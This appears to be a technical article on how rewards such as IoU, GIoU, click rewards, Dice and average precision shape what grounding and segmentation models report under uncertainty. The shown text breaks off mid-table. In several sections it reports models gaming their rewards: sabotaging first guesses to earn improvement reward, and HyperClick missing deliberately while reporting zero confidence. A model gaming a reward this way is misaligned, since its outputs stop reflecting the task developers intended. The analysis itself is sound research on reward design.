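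### Generalized IoU and tight boxes

Plain IoU is zero for every box that misses the object, whether by one pixel or by the width of the photograph. Generalized IoU adds a penalty for the empty space between the two boxes:

GIoU(A, B) = IoU(A, B) − (|C| − |A ∪ B|)/|C|,

where C is the smallest box that encloses both. It runs from −1 to 1. Yan, Chen and Zou (2026), in *Start Small, Think Big*, shift it to run from 0 to 2 and add a format term, which doesn't change the best box. With this reward, a group of eight answers that all miss still has an order, so GRPO can move the model towards the object.

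If one box lies inside the other, C is the larger box, so the penalty is zero and GIoU equals IoU. Everything above about a single uncertain edge or nested candidates therefore still applies. The two rewards differ when the candidates are separate. For example, the candidates might be three equally likely men standing in a row, each one unit wide, with one-unit gaps between them.

| Report | Expected IoU | Expected GIoU |
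|---|---|---|
| Box around the man in the middle | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Box around all three | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under IoU the model should pick one man, and under GIoU it should draw a box around the whole row. The larger box is certain to contain the right man, but a reader can't tell that it stands for three candidates and might take it for one wide object. A change that developers make to help training early on has also changed what an uncertain model should report. (Researchers who work on segmentation, including Mehrab and colleagues, write "gIoU" for something else, the ordinary IoU averaged over test questions.)

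Some rewards instead favor smaller boxes. Mehrab and colleagues want a model to find parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug, but untrained models tend to box the whole mug, so they add a compactness reward. This is the share of the predicted box that overlaps the annotated one, minus a penalty that grows as the predicted area exceeds the true area and reaches its maximum of one point when the predicted area is twice the true area. Any box that lies entirely inside the object gets the full compactness reward, however small it is. The total reward weights the final answer's IoU by 2 and compactness by 1. Counting only those two terms, the best length for the uniform example falls from 1.025 to about 0.78, and the chance of containing the whole object falls from 52% to 28%. The correction is sensible for a model that habitually boxes too much, but it leads a model that is only uncertain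 to produce boxes that are systematically too small.

### Rewarding improvement on a first guess

Mehrab and colleagues also have the model check its own work. It gives a first box, criticises it, and then gives a final box that may be the same. To encourage useful corrections, they reward improvement. Let a be the IoU of the first box, b that of the final box, and c the IoU that SAM3, an existing segmentation model, reaches on the same example. The improvement reward is

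max(0, b − max(a, c)),

so the model gains only if its final box beats both its own first attempt and SAM3.

One experiment removed c from the reward, leaving max(0, b − a). The IoU of the first box rose at the start of training and then collapsed towards zero, because a worse first guess leaves more room to improve. The collapse didn't occur when c was restored.

Adding up the IoU terms shows what c contributes. The full reward also includes a and b themselves, plus a penalty of b − a when the final box is worse than the first. Without c, the terms sum to

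a + b + (b − a) = 2b.

The first guess cancels out of the total reward, because a model that starts with a terrible box loses reward for that box and gets exactly the same amount back as improvement. This explains why nothing stopped the collapse, but not what started it. If the first box had not earned its own reward, the sum would have been 2b − a, and a bad first guess would have been strictly better. With c included, a first guess worse than SAM3's lowers the total, because improving it would raise a without reducing the improvement reward. This incentive ends once the first guess matches SAM3's, and it is absent on examples where SAM3 finds nothing, since c is then zero.

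Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, got bad first guesses for a different reason. Their model draws a box, sees it on the image and revises it twice. The reward depends only on the last box and the format, so it can't directly correct a poor first box. They first trained the model on examples that began with artificially distorted boxes, and during reinforcement learning it produced similarly poor first boxes. The problem went away when they built the examples from the model's own mistakes.

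Even after that repair, revising didn't help. The original model's accuracy was 79.6%. The revising model's first box reached 79.4%, and its last box, the only one whose overlap the reward measured, reached 73.9%. Using the best of the three boxes for each image raised accuracy to 82.0%, but picking it requires the annotation. Tripathy and Krishnan also asked the model whether each box was correct. Its stated confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (about 0.22) and averaged about 40% even on correct boxes. An IoU reward doesn't train a model to state accurate confidence, because it never scores a probability.

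### Reading uncertainty from repeated samples

If one box can't show a model's uncertainty, a user might sample many boxes and see how much they vary. Li and colleagues studied this variation through entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. During reinforcement learning, entropy fell sharply in models trained on mathematics but stayed high in models trained with an IoU reward, especially on the digits of the coordinates.

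They attribute this to the shape of the reward. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, while dozens or hundreds of boxes can have nearly the same IoU. They describe the change in entropy after one update as approximately

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A),

where π is the probability of an answer, A its advantage and η the learning rate. Entropy falls when the model reinforces answers that were already likely. With so many good boxes, each one is individually unlikely, so training keeps reinforcing improbable answers and the distribution stays wide. Noisy annotations add to the effect by blurring the difference between a good box and the best one.

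The spread of sampled boxes is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. On an object 500 pixels long, moving one edge by 5 pixels changes the IoU by about 1%, so an IoU reward does little to make the model settle on one coordinate, even if it can locate the edge exactly. Conversely, a model that fully maximised expected IoU would give the same best box every time, even if it was very uncertain of the object's length.

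Changing the spread of sampled boxes directly is risky. When Li and colleagues added entropy to the reward for InternVL3-8B, accuracy on RefCOCO fell to about 1%. Their own method adjusts the advantages of good answers more gently, and a single coefficient determines whether entropy rises or falls. The method improved average accuracy over plain GRPO by 0.25 to 1.06 points on three models, using settings that lowered entropy for two models and raised it for the third. On InternVL3-8B, settings that pushed entropy in opposite directions gave accuracies of 92.2% and 91.6% on RefCOCO's validation images. The coefficient thus changed the variety of sampled boxes but had little effect on how often they were right.

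## Click rewards for screen elements

A model that operates a computer has to work out where to click to follow an instruction such as "save the file". Researchers call this graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. Given a screenshot and an instruction, the model outputs a point to click, or a box whose centre becomes the click. The click counts as correct if it lands inside the box that an annotator drew around the right element. Two common test sets are ScreenSpot-v2, which mixes phone, desktop and web screens, and ScreenSpot-Pro, which has high-resolution screenshots of professional software with much smaller targets.

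The target is a region of the screen, but only the point clicked affects the outcome. A model can't widen a click to show that it is unsure, so its uncertainty can only change where it clicks.

### Three rewards for a click

The simplest reward copies the test:

R_hit = 1 if the click is inside the element's box, and 0 otherwise.

*Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard recipe for training with GRPO, and recent systems such as *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) still use it.

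Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, object that it rewards a click on a button's edge as much as one at its centre. They add a bonus for nearness to the centre. Let d be 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge of the box, measured along whichever axis is further off. Then

R = 1 + exp(−C × d²) inside the box, and 0 outside,

where the constant C controls how fast the bonus fades.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, have a different complaint, which is that missing by one pixel earns the same as missing by the whole screen. Their reward has no edge. For a click at (x, y) and an element centred at (c_x, c_y), the first term is

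R_point = exp(−½ [(x − c_x)²/σ_x² + (y − c_y)²/σ_y²]).

The widths σ_x and σ_y are half the element's width and height, so large elements tolerate larger errors. The second term compares the whole predicted box with the true one. It turns each box into a normal distribution, N_p and N_t, and measures their overlap:

R_overlap = ∫ √(N_p(z) × N_t(z)) dz.

This equals 1 for identical boxes and falls as their centres or sizes diverge. Tang and colleagues justify the bell shape with data on human clicks, which cluster around the centres of buttons. But the scatter in those clicks presumably comes mostly from people who know which button they want.

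### Two buttons

Suppose the instruction is "save" and the screen has two save buttons side by side, one for the file and one for the settings. Under the hit reward, the expected reward of a click is the probability that the element under it is the right one. Clicking anywhere on the more likely button maximises the expected reward, even if the probabilities are 51% and 49%. Similarly, a hit-or-miss reward for intervals of a fixed length elicits the most probable one. The UI-AGILE reward favours the same button but also encourages clicking its centre.

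The Gaussian reward can favour a point between the buttons. Let their centres be a distance D apart, and measure x from the midpoint. If the buttons are equally likely and the same size, the expected point reward is

E[R] = ½ exp(−(x − D/2)²/(2σ²)) + ½ exp(−(x + D/2)²/(2σ²)).

By symmetry, the slope at the midpoint is zero, and the curvature there has the same sign as (D/2)² − σ². If the centres are less than 2σ apart, the midpoint is the best click. Beyond 2σ, it becomes a dip between two peaks, which move towards the buttons as D grows. At 3σ, each peak is within 0.04σ of a button's centre. The midpoint is best for close buttons because the reward near its top is approximately 1 − distance²/(2σ²). This is a form of squared error, which elicits the mean, and the mean of two button positions may be a place with no button.

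A fixed σ is therefore risky on a crowded screen. Suppose three toolbar icons sit in a row with adjacent centres 40 pixels apart, and σ is 50 pixels. The model assigns zero probability to the middle icon and 50% to each outer one. Clicking an outer icon earns 0.64 on average, while clicking the middle one earns 0.73, so the reward favours the icon that the model has ruled out.

*Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) limits this problem with a steeper curve, exp(−(δ_x⁴ + δ_y⁴)), where each δ is the error divided by a tolerance. For two equally likely buttons in a row, clicking the midpoint maximises expected reward only if their centres are less than about 1.8 tolerances apart.

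### What the adaptive width changes

Scaling σ with the element solves most of the problem for equal buttons. If σ is half the button's width, 2σ is one width, and the centres of two buttons that don't overlap are at least one width apart. If there is any gap between the buttons, the best click under the point term is inside one of them. Larger multiples lose this property. Tang and colleagues also tried a σ of two and three widths, which would make the midpoint the best click for centres up to four and six widths apart.

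The overlap term weakens the protection. For a predicted box of the right size, it falls off like a Gaussian with twice the standard deviation, so it rewards a compromise between candidates that are farther apart. The model can also enlarge its box to overlap more with both candidates. With both terms, the midpoint is best whenever the gap is less than about 11% of the buttons' width. The table gives expected rewards for two equally likely buttons, each 100 pixels wide, with a 5-pixel gap.

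| Reward | Centre of one button | Middle of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0.50 | 0 |
| UI-AGILE | 1.00 | 0 |
| GUI-G², point term only | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GUI-G², both terms | 1.34 | 1.46 |

With only the point term, the best click is about 25 pixels inside one of the buttons and earns slightly more reward than a click in the gap. With both terms, the best answer is a box about 130 pixels wide, centred on the gap, so the resulting click would hit neither button. If the gap is 20 pixels, the best click is inside a button again.

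The adaptive width also biases the model towards small elements. Suppose the instruction is "search", and a 200-pixel search box touches a 40-pixel search button. If the box was the target, a click on the button earns 0.49 from the point term, because σ for the box is 100 pixels, but if the button was the target, a click on the centre of the box earns almost nothing. The model should therefore click the button whenever its probability is above about one third, even if the box is nearly twice as likely.

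The UI-AGILE bonus can also lead a model to give up a click that is certain to hit. If the target is either a whole row or a checkbox at the end of that row, a click on the checkbox hits in both cases, so it has the highest expected hit reward. But if the row's bonus is negligible that far from its centre, a click on the centre of the row has a higher expected UI-AGILE reward whenever the checkbox has less than a one-third chance of being the target.

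Ambiguous instructions are common in some interfaces. Yuan and colleagues generated 3,586 instructions for a code-hosting site, each consisting of "click the link" and the link's text, and 494 of them matched more than one element. In 193 of these cases, every match did the same thing, such as opening the same profile. Three strong models clicked the element labeled as the target only 29–35% of the time, but their clicks had the right effect at least 91% of the time. In the other 301 cases, the matching elements did different things, and the models often chose wrongly. With more natural instructions, fewer would probably match several elements equally well. Crediting equivalent clicks in the training reward did not consistently improve results across three training runs and four test sets.

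### Do continuous rewards help?

The benchmarks count hits, so a model that fully maximised the hit reward would also get the highest expected score on them. A Gaussian reward has a different optimum, which can only lower the score, so if it produces a better score, the gain has to come from easier learning.

Rewarding only hits can make learning slow. Lian and colleagues found that between 19% and 38% of their training samples would have given no signal in the first epoch, because every sampled click missed. A Gaussian reward still ranks those misses. For a 40-pixel button, a click 150 pixels away receives less than a trillionth from the point term but about 0.001 from the overlap term. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify such small differences.

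Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several rewards and measured accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8% |
| Hit | 87.4% |
| Gaussian, paid only inside the box | 88.4% |
| Gaussian with a fixed width | 87.8% |
| Overlap term only | 90.2% |
| Point term only | 92.1% |
| Both terms, adaptive width | 93.3% |

The hit reward left the model slightly worse than before training, which suggests a weak baseline, so the 4.9-point gain from rewarding near misses may overstate the benefit of a denser signal. In *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached 92.3% on the same benchmark with a hit reward and the same original model, only one point below the full Gaussian reward. However, they used different training data, and points instead of boxes.

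Variation between runs is another reason for caution. Yuan and colleagues found that changing the random seed can move ScreenSpot-v2 accuracy by up to 2.6 points, and that none of 29 recent papers reported this variation. Tang and colleagues list a variant with σ at half the element's width and height, which is the same as their standard setting, but the variant scored 91.4% and the standard setting 93.3%. This difference may be due to variation between runs.

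Other comparisons show smaller or no gains. Lian and colleagues report a 10% improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro from their centre bonus and a slight one on ScreenSpot-v2. Their reward is zero outside the box, so it ranks only the hits, which gives GRPO something to learn from when all the sampled clicks succeed. However, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) tested a similar bonus, and accuracy ended marginally lower than with the hit reward. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a hit reward for clicks, plus a small bonus for naming the right type of action. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached 66.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 47.5% for Tang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. Shi and colleagues started from a newer model and used far more training data, so this isn't a fair test of the two rewards, but it shows that a model can do well without a Gaussian reward for clicks.

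The evidence suggests that a denser reward signal helps with weak models or difficult training sets, but the benefit seems small for a model that already hits the target often. None of these experiments isolates the harm from the shifted optimum. Measuring it would require a test set of ambiguous instructions and a count of clicks that land between the candidate elements.

### Asking for a confidence

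None of the three rewards asks the model to state its uncertainty. A click at odds of 51 to 49 looks the same as one the model is sure of. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a model, HyperClick, to write a confidence ĉ between 0 and 1 after each click. The reward adds two terms to a point for correct formatting:

R_hit + 1 − (ĉ − T)².

T is a Gaussian that equals 1 at the centre of the true element and is set to 0 outside the element's box. Since the penalty is a squared error, the best stated confidence ĉ is the expected value of T. If the model clicks the centre of a button that has probability p of being the true element, the best ĉ is p. It is lower for a click near the edge. With the paper's settings, a model that is certain it has clicked the middle of one edge of the true element should state a confidence of only 14%.

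On ScreenSpot-Pro, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.25 for HyperClick, compared with 0.48 to 0.63 for three other models. A gap of 0.25 is still large.

The reward needs the hit term. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the confidence term alone, the model learned to miss on purpose and report a confidence of 0, and accuracy fell to 2.1%. Under that term, an honest click on the centre of a button earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, while a deliberate miss with ĉ = 0 always earns 1. Adding the hit reward raises the honest click's average to 1 + p², which is above 1 for any p above zero and larger for the likelier button.

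### Reading uncertainty from repeated answers

Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, infer uncertainty from the spread of repeated answers instead. Their method needs no annotations. The model answers the same question 64 times, and each predicted box adds one vote to every pixel it covers. The final answer is the largest connected region with the maximum number of votes. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 80.1% to 82.6% on ScreenSpot-v2 and from 20.2% to 23.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

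Models that output points gained less, between 0 and 1 percentage point on ScreenSpot-v2. Du and colleagues expand each point into a 50-pixel square before voting and suggest that these squares represent the model's focus poorly. The squares can also recreate the midpoint problem. If the clicks split between two icons 40 pixels apart, all the squares overlap in a 10-pixel strip halfway between them, and that strip gets the most votes.

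Du and colleagues then turned the votes into a training reward, the average number of votes per pixel in a predicted box divided by the maximum. They trained on the ScreenSpot-v2 questions without the answers, and accuracy for the same model rose to 85.1%. It also rose to 24.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which they had not used for training. The reward favours agreement, whether or not the majority is right. If nine of 16 boxes surround one button and seven surround another, the first group gets a reward of 1 each and the second 0.78, so training moves the model towards the majority and reduces the spread that indicated its uncertainty. Du and colleagues had to sample with more randomness to vote again after training. The reward is also 1 for any box, however small, that lies inside the region with the most votes.

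*GUI-AC* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures certainty as the share of sampled answers whose reward passes a threshold, and uses it to strengthen the penalty for likely but wrong answers. Computing that share requires the annotated box, so the measure can't be used to warn a user after training.

Region consistency uses the spread of samples to choose a better answer but doesn't measure how much the user should trust it. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) estimates this by sampling ten answers and computing an uncertainty score, which rises when two regions of the screen receive similar numbers of clicks, as with two identical exit buttons. In tests on six models, a wrong click had a higher score than a correct one between 63% and 82% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%. The spread may therefore be more informative about which element is right than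 about where its edges are. The lowest figure was for GTA1-7B, which was trained with a hit reward. As with IoU, fully maximising that reward could remove the spread, but one model is weak evidence for this effect.

Wang and colleagues use held-out data to find a cut-off that limits the share of accepted clicks that are wrong, and pass the remaining questions to a stronger model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Holo1.5-7B alone scored 52.4%, Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 53.3%, and the two together scored 58.7%. The limit in that test was 34%, so up to about a third of the accepted clicks could still be wrong, which is too many for a system that approves payments.

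## Segmentation masks and the Dice score

A segmentation mask marks every pixel that belongs to an object, so it can follow shapes that a box can't, such as a tumour or a blood vessel. But it gives only a yes or no for each pixel, while the model's belief is a distribution over whole masks. The marginal map m summarises that belief by giving the probability that each pixel belongs to the object. For the ship in fog, m is 1 over the first 60 pixels, 0.4 over the next 40, and 0 beyond them.

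Two scores are common for masks. Pixel accuracy is the share of the image that the mask labels correctly. The Dice score, which dominates in medical imaging, is twice the shared area of two masks divided by the sum of their areas:

Dice(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

Researchers often prefer Dice to pixel accuracy because an empty mask is 99% accurate on a scan where the tumour fills 1% of the pixels. For a single known true mask, Dice equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks predicted masks in the same order as IoU.

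### The best mask under each score

Accuracy scores each pixel separately. If a pixel has probability m of being in the region, the model is correct with probability m if it includes the pixel and 1 − m if it leaves it out. The best mask therefore contains every pixel where m is above 1/2.

Dice ties the pixels together through its denominator. Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022), in *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels*, analyse a version that first averages the possible labels into m and then scores a mask s against that average:

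D(s) = 2 × (sum of m over s) / (|s| + |m|).

Here |s| is the area of the mask and |m| is the sum of m over the whole image, which is the object's expected area. Let D* be the highest score any mask can reach. Then every mask satisfies

(sum of 2m − D* over s) ≤ D* × |m|,

and the best mask reaches equality. It must therefore make the left side as large as possible, which means including the pixels where 2m is above D* and leaving out those where it is below. The inclusion threshold is half the best attainable Dice score. Since D* is at most 1, this threshold is never stricter than the threshold for accuracy.

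Suppose a core of area 1 certainly belongs to an object, and a fringe of area 2 belongs to it with probability 0.4. The object's expected area is 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8.

| Mask | Area | Expected area labelled wrongly | Dice against the averaged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 1 | 0.8 | 2/2.8 = 0.714 |
| Core and fringe | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6/4.8 = 0.75 |

Accuracy is highest when the mask covers only the core. Dice is highest when it also includes the fringe, because 0.4 is above half of 0.75. The core-only mask is 44% smaller than the expected area, and the mask with the fringe is 67% larger.

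The Dice threshold also depends on the rest of the image. If the core had an area of 3, the best score would be 0.88 and the threshold 0.44, so the same fringe would drop out of the mask even though its probability hadn't changed. A doctor therefore can't tell from the mask how likely a pixel inside it is to be tumour. The threshold falls as the object becomes blurrier, so Dice makes the model more inclusive on the images where it is least certain, while a fixed penalty for size has the opposite effect.

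### How far the area can drift

Nordström and colleagues prove bounds on the area of the best mask. Let v be the expected area as a share of the image.

| Score | Smallest possible area | Largest possible area |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2v − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 2v, or 1 if that is larger |
| Dice | v² | 1 |

Each of these bounds is sharp, meaning that some marginal map reaches it. To illustrate the upper bound for Dice, suppose a lesion fills exactly 1% of a scan and is equally likely to be anywhere. A mask that covers a share x of the scan scores 2 × 0.01x/(x + 0.01). This rises with x, so the best report is the entire scan, which scores about 0.02. Under accuracy, the best report is an empty mask.

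They also prove that the best mask under accuracy is never larger than the best mask under Dice, and that the two scores have the same best mask once the area is fixed. That mask contains the most probable pixels. A developer who wants an unbiased area can therefore add pixels from most to least probable until the mask reaches the expected area.

Nordström and colleagues computed the best masks for two medical datasets to see how much this matters. The Gold Atlas contains pelvic scans of 19 patients, in which five experts each outlined nine structures. The other has 1,018 cases with lung nodules, which four experts outlined. For the marginal map, they used the share of experts who had marked each pixel. The table gives the average volume of the best mask divided by the expected volume.

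| Structure | Accuracy | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary bladder | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prostate | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Seminal vesicles | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Neurovascular bundles | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Lung nodules | 1.00 | 1.43 |

The choice of score makes no difference for large organs with clear edges, but for the thin neurovascular bundles, the best Dice mask is over 60% larger than the best accuracy mask. For individual lung nodule cases, the ratio of mask volume to expected volume ranged from 0 to 2 under accuracy and from 0.45 to 4 under Dice. If only one of the four experts marked a nodule, its expected volume would be a quarter of the marked volume. The best accuracy mask would leave the nodule out, for a ratio of 0, and the best Dice mask would include all of it, for a ratio of 4.

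### Averaging labels or averaging scores

A training reward usually compares each mask with one recorded mask, so training averages the scores rather than the labels. The two procedures are equivalent for accuracy but can differ for Dice, because its denominator includes the true area. Nordström and colleagues note that the two procedures agree exactly if the object's area is always the same, and approximately if it varies little, which they say is common in medical images.

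In the core-and-fringe example, the answer depends on whether the fringe must belong to the object entirely or not at all, or whether each piece can belong separately. The table shows average Dice scores when the fringe has equal pieces, each with an independent 0.4 probability of belonging to the object.

| Fringe | Core only | Core and fringe |
|---|---|---|
| One piece | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 4 pieces | 0.737 | 0.737 |
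| 16 pieces | 0.720 | 0.747 |
| Averaged labels | 0.714 | 0.750 |

With a single piece, the true area is either 1 or 3, and the core alone is the better report. With many pieces, the area stays close to 1.8 and the scores approach those for averaged labels. Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022) simulated this geometry in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias*. With one uncertain region around a certain core, the best report began to include the region at a probability of exactly 0.5, whatever the region's size. With 4 or 16 independent regions, it began to include them at a lower probability, especially when the uncertain area was large.

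The two procedures disagree completely on the lung nodule that one expert in four marked. If the reward averages scores, reporting the marked area earns 1 against that expert's mask and 0 against the other three, an average of 0.25. An empty mask averages 0.75, provided that two empty masks count as a perfect match. The large ratios for nodules therefore reflect what averaged labels favour, and a reward based on one recorded mask at a time could favour the opposite.

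The best mask for averaged scores is harder to compute. In *RankSEG*, Dai and Li (2022) solve the case where pixels are independent given the image. The best mask then contains the most probable pixels, up to a number that must be computed for each image, so no fixed threshold is optimal. They contrast this with a classification result in which a single threshold, equal to half the best score, is optimal for all the data. They warn that the pooled score used in that result can overlook small objects.

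Neighbouring pixels are rarely independent, however. Wang and Dai (2026), in *On the Relaxation of Conditional Independence Assumption for Image Segmentation*, show that in general a pixel's contribution to the average score of a mask with area τ is proportional to

m × E[1/(τ + Γ)],

where Γ is the object's area in the cases where the pixel belongs to it. Pixels that belong to small versions of the object therefore count for more. Suppose a scan shows either a small spot of area 1, with probability 0.4, or a large lesion elsewhere. The large lesion always covers a centre of area 1, plus one of three equally likely regions of area 10. The best mask is the spot alone, with an average score of 0.40, even though the centre has a higher probability of 0.6. Reporting every part of the possible large lesion earns only 0.31. In this case, no threshold on m gives the best mask.

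Wang and Dai make the calculation practical by assuming that the correlation between two pixels fades with distance. Their method beat both the usual cut-off at 1/2 and the version that assumes pixels are independent, with the clearest gains on small or low-contrast objects.

### A reward for a chosen threshold

A developer who wants to control the threshold can pay for each pixel separately. Each reported pixel earns 1 − t if it is inside the object and loses t if it is outside. A pixel with probability m then has an expected reward of

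(1 − t)m − t(1 − m) = m − t,

so the best mask is every pixel where m is above t. Added up over the mask, this is the same as the earlier reward for forged scans that pays for overlap and charges for area. In the example, the model should report the core alone if t is 0.5 and include the fringe if t is 0.3, however the pieces of the fringe are correlated.

The right t depends on how bad each of the two errors is. If missing a pixel of tumour is nine times as bad as treating a pixel of healthy tissue, t should be 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, t should be 0.5, and the mask that maximises expected reward also maximises expected accuracy.

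Mathematicians who study random sets call the region where m is at least t a Vorob'ev quantile. Fissler and colleagues write the score as a penalty,

t × (reported area outside the object) + (1 − t) × (object area that the report misses),

and show that it stays proper if the developer weights some parts of the image more heavily, for example to penalise errors near the spinal cord. It is strictly proper under two further conditions. The pixels where m equals t exactly must not form a patch of their own, since including such a patch makes no difference to the expected penalty. The region must also have no isolated points or hairlines, because these have no area and so cost nothing to add or leave out.

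They also show that partial improvements never lower the expected reward. If one mask contains the best mask and a second contains the first, the first scores at least as well as the second. The same holds for masks that are too small. This helps in training because a model whose masks are too large gains by trimming them, even if it doesn't reach the optimum at once.

### Pixels and whole objects

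When only one edge is uncertain, a Vorob'ev quantile does control the probability of covering the whole object. A point x pixels from the bow belongs to the ship if the ship is at least x pixels long. The region where m is at least t therefore ends at the 1 − t quantile of the length, and with t = 0.1 it contains the whole ship with a probability of at least 90%. Fissler and colleagues point out that their penalty reduces to the ordinary quantile scores in one-dimensional cases like this.

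The guarantee fails when many parts are uncertain. Suppose 16 small patches around a tumour each have a 5% chance of belonging to it. With t = 0.1, the best mask leaves out all of them. If the patches are independent, the mask contains the whole tumour only 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44% of the time. If either all of them belong to the tumour or none do, it does so 95% of the time. Both cases have the same marginal map and therefore the same best mask, so a reader can't tell which case applies.

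A Vorob'ev quantile therefore sets a confidence level for individual pixels. The mask contains exactly the pixels that belong to the object with a probability of at least t, so on average at least a share t of its area lies inside the object. A surgeon who needs a margin that contains the entire tumour needs a different guarantee. One way to get it is to lower t until the mask contains the whole tumour in 90% of held-out scans, as in conformal prediction.

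### Soft-Dice training and calibration

A neural network for segmentation usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which developers then cut at 1/2 to get a mask. Many train it with soft-Dice, a loss that puts these numbers directly into the Dice formula. With outputs p and recorded labels y, the loss is

1 − 2 × Σ p y / (Σ p + Σ y).

The soft-Dice loss doesn't reward honest probabilities. Nordström, Maki and colleagues (2023) prove in *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* that, for averaged labels, the best output is 1 where m is above half the best Dice score and 0 where it is below. The fringe with a probability of 0.4 therefore gets an output of 1. Cross-entropy, the main alternative, is a strictly proper score for each pixel, so its best output is m itself.

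Bertels and colleagues measured the effect on volume. One of their tasks was to predict, from scans taken before treatment, how much brain tissue a stroke would destroy. The damage depends partly on how the treatment goes, which the scans can't show. With a medium-sized network, the sum of the cross-entropy outputs was 2.9 ml too small on average. Thresholding those outputs at 1/2 gave masks that were 23.0 ml too small, and soft-Dice gave masks that were 13.7 ml too large. The theory predicts this order. The soft-Dice bias shrank to 2.5 ml with their largest network, and that network had almost no bias for teeth on X-rays, where the labels are less ambiguous.

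*Beyond scalar losses* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2026) explains the extreme outputs through the training updates. Suppose the network can't tell a group of pixels apart, and a share r of them belongs to the object. The object pixels push the group's common output up, and the other pixels push it down. Under cross-entropy, these pushes balance when the output equals r. Under soft-Dice, the strength of each push barely depends on how close the output is to the label, so one direction stays stronger and the output moves to 0 or 1.

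They tested this on photographs of blood vessels in the retina by grouping pixels by the network's predicted probability and comparing that probability with the share of pixels in each group that were vessel. In the worst group, the gap was 35 percentage points after soft-Dice training and 5 after cross-entropy. The Dice scores were nearly equal, at 88.0% and 87.5%, so a developer who checked only Dice would not notice the difference in calibration.

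Their fix changes the soft-Dice update so that each pixel's contribution is proportional to its error. On the retinal images, it also cut the worst gap to 5 points, with a Dice score of 87.6%. It raised the Dice score from 65% to 74% on breast masses but lowered it from 76.6% to 74.0% on kidney tumours.

The repair still doesn't make honest probabilities optimal. If D is the current soft-Dice score, the new pushes balance when

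p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) × (2 − D)/D.

The output p equals r only if D is 1 or the pixels are certain. With D = 0.75, pixels with a true share of 40% get an output of about 53%. The output exceeds 1/2 exactly when r exceeds D/2, so the repaired network still has the Dice threshold built in, but its outputs are now graded instead of all-or-nothing.

*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) proposes adding the calibration error to the loss as a second term. When Lux and colleagues combined this term with soft-Dice on the retinal images, the worst gap fell to 6 points, but the Dice score fell to 86.0%. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) instead compares five methods that adjust a trained model's outputs. On four datasets, four of the methods changed the Dice score by less than 4%, while the fifth, Meta-cal, lowered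 it by between 8% and 53%.

Keeping the belief and the report separate is simpler. Nordström, Hult and Maki (2023), in *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation*, train with cross-entropy to estimate m and then choose a mask for Dice. For each image, they find the best attainable Dice score under the estimated m and threshold m at half that score. In tests on three organs with four levels of artificial label noise, cross-entropy with the usual threshold of 1/2 did consistently worse than soft-Dice, but with the new threshold it did as well or better. The same model can also produce a mask for any other t, or an unbiased estimate of the volume, without retraining.

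## Lists of detected objects

A mask merges everything it marks into one region. A detector has to separate the objects, so it outputs a list of boxes, each with a class name. The correct length of the list isn't known in advance, and the model's uncertainty can now include whether an object exists as well as where it ends. A reward for lists has to specify how to match boxes to objects and how much to penalize extra boxes.

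### Average precision

The standard score for detectors is average precision (AP). A conventional detector gives every box a confidence score, and the evaluation program goes through the boxes from most to least confident. A box is a hit if its IoU with a true object of the same class reaches a threshold such as 0.5 and no earlier box has been matched to that object. After each box, the program computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are hits) and recall (the share of true objects found so far).

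| Box | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | False | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Hit | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | False | 1/2 | 1 |

AP adds up the precision at each hit and divides by the number of true objects, which gives (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. COCO's program smooths the precision values slightly, which hardly matters here. If the false box in second place had come last, AP would have been 1. The fourth box doesn't affect the score, and a hundred more false boxes after it wouldn't either. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes and usually over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

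Ignoring the tail of the list makes sense for a conventional detector, because its users discard boxes below a confidence threshold they choose. Vision-language models usually output boxes without confidence scores, so their users get the whole list.

### The VLM-R1 experiment

Shen and colleagues used AP as a training reward in the same project that rewarded single boxes with IoU. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a dataset that describes objects in full sentences. Each prompt listed descriptions that fitted something in the image, plus one to three taken from other images, and the model had to draw boxes around the objects that were present. They tested the model on OVDEval and on a subset of COCO without the most crowded categories. OVDEval covers logos, landmarks, positions and negation, among other things, and uses a version of AP designed to resist inflated lists.

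| Training reward | COCO subset, mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.46 |
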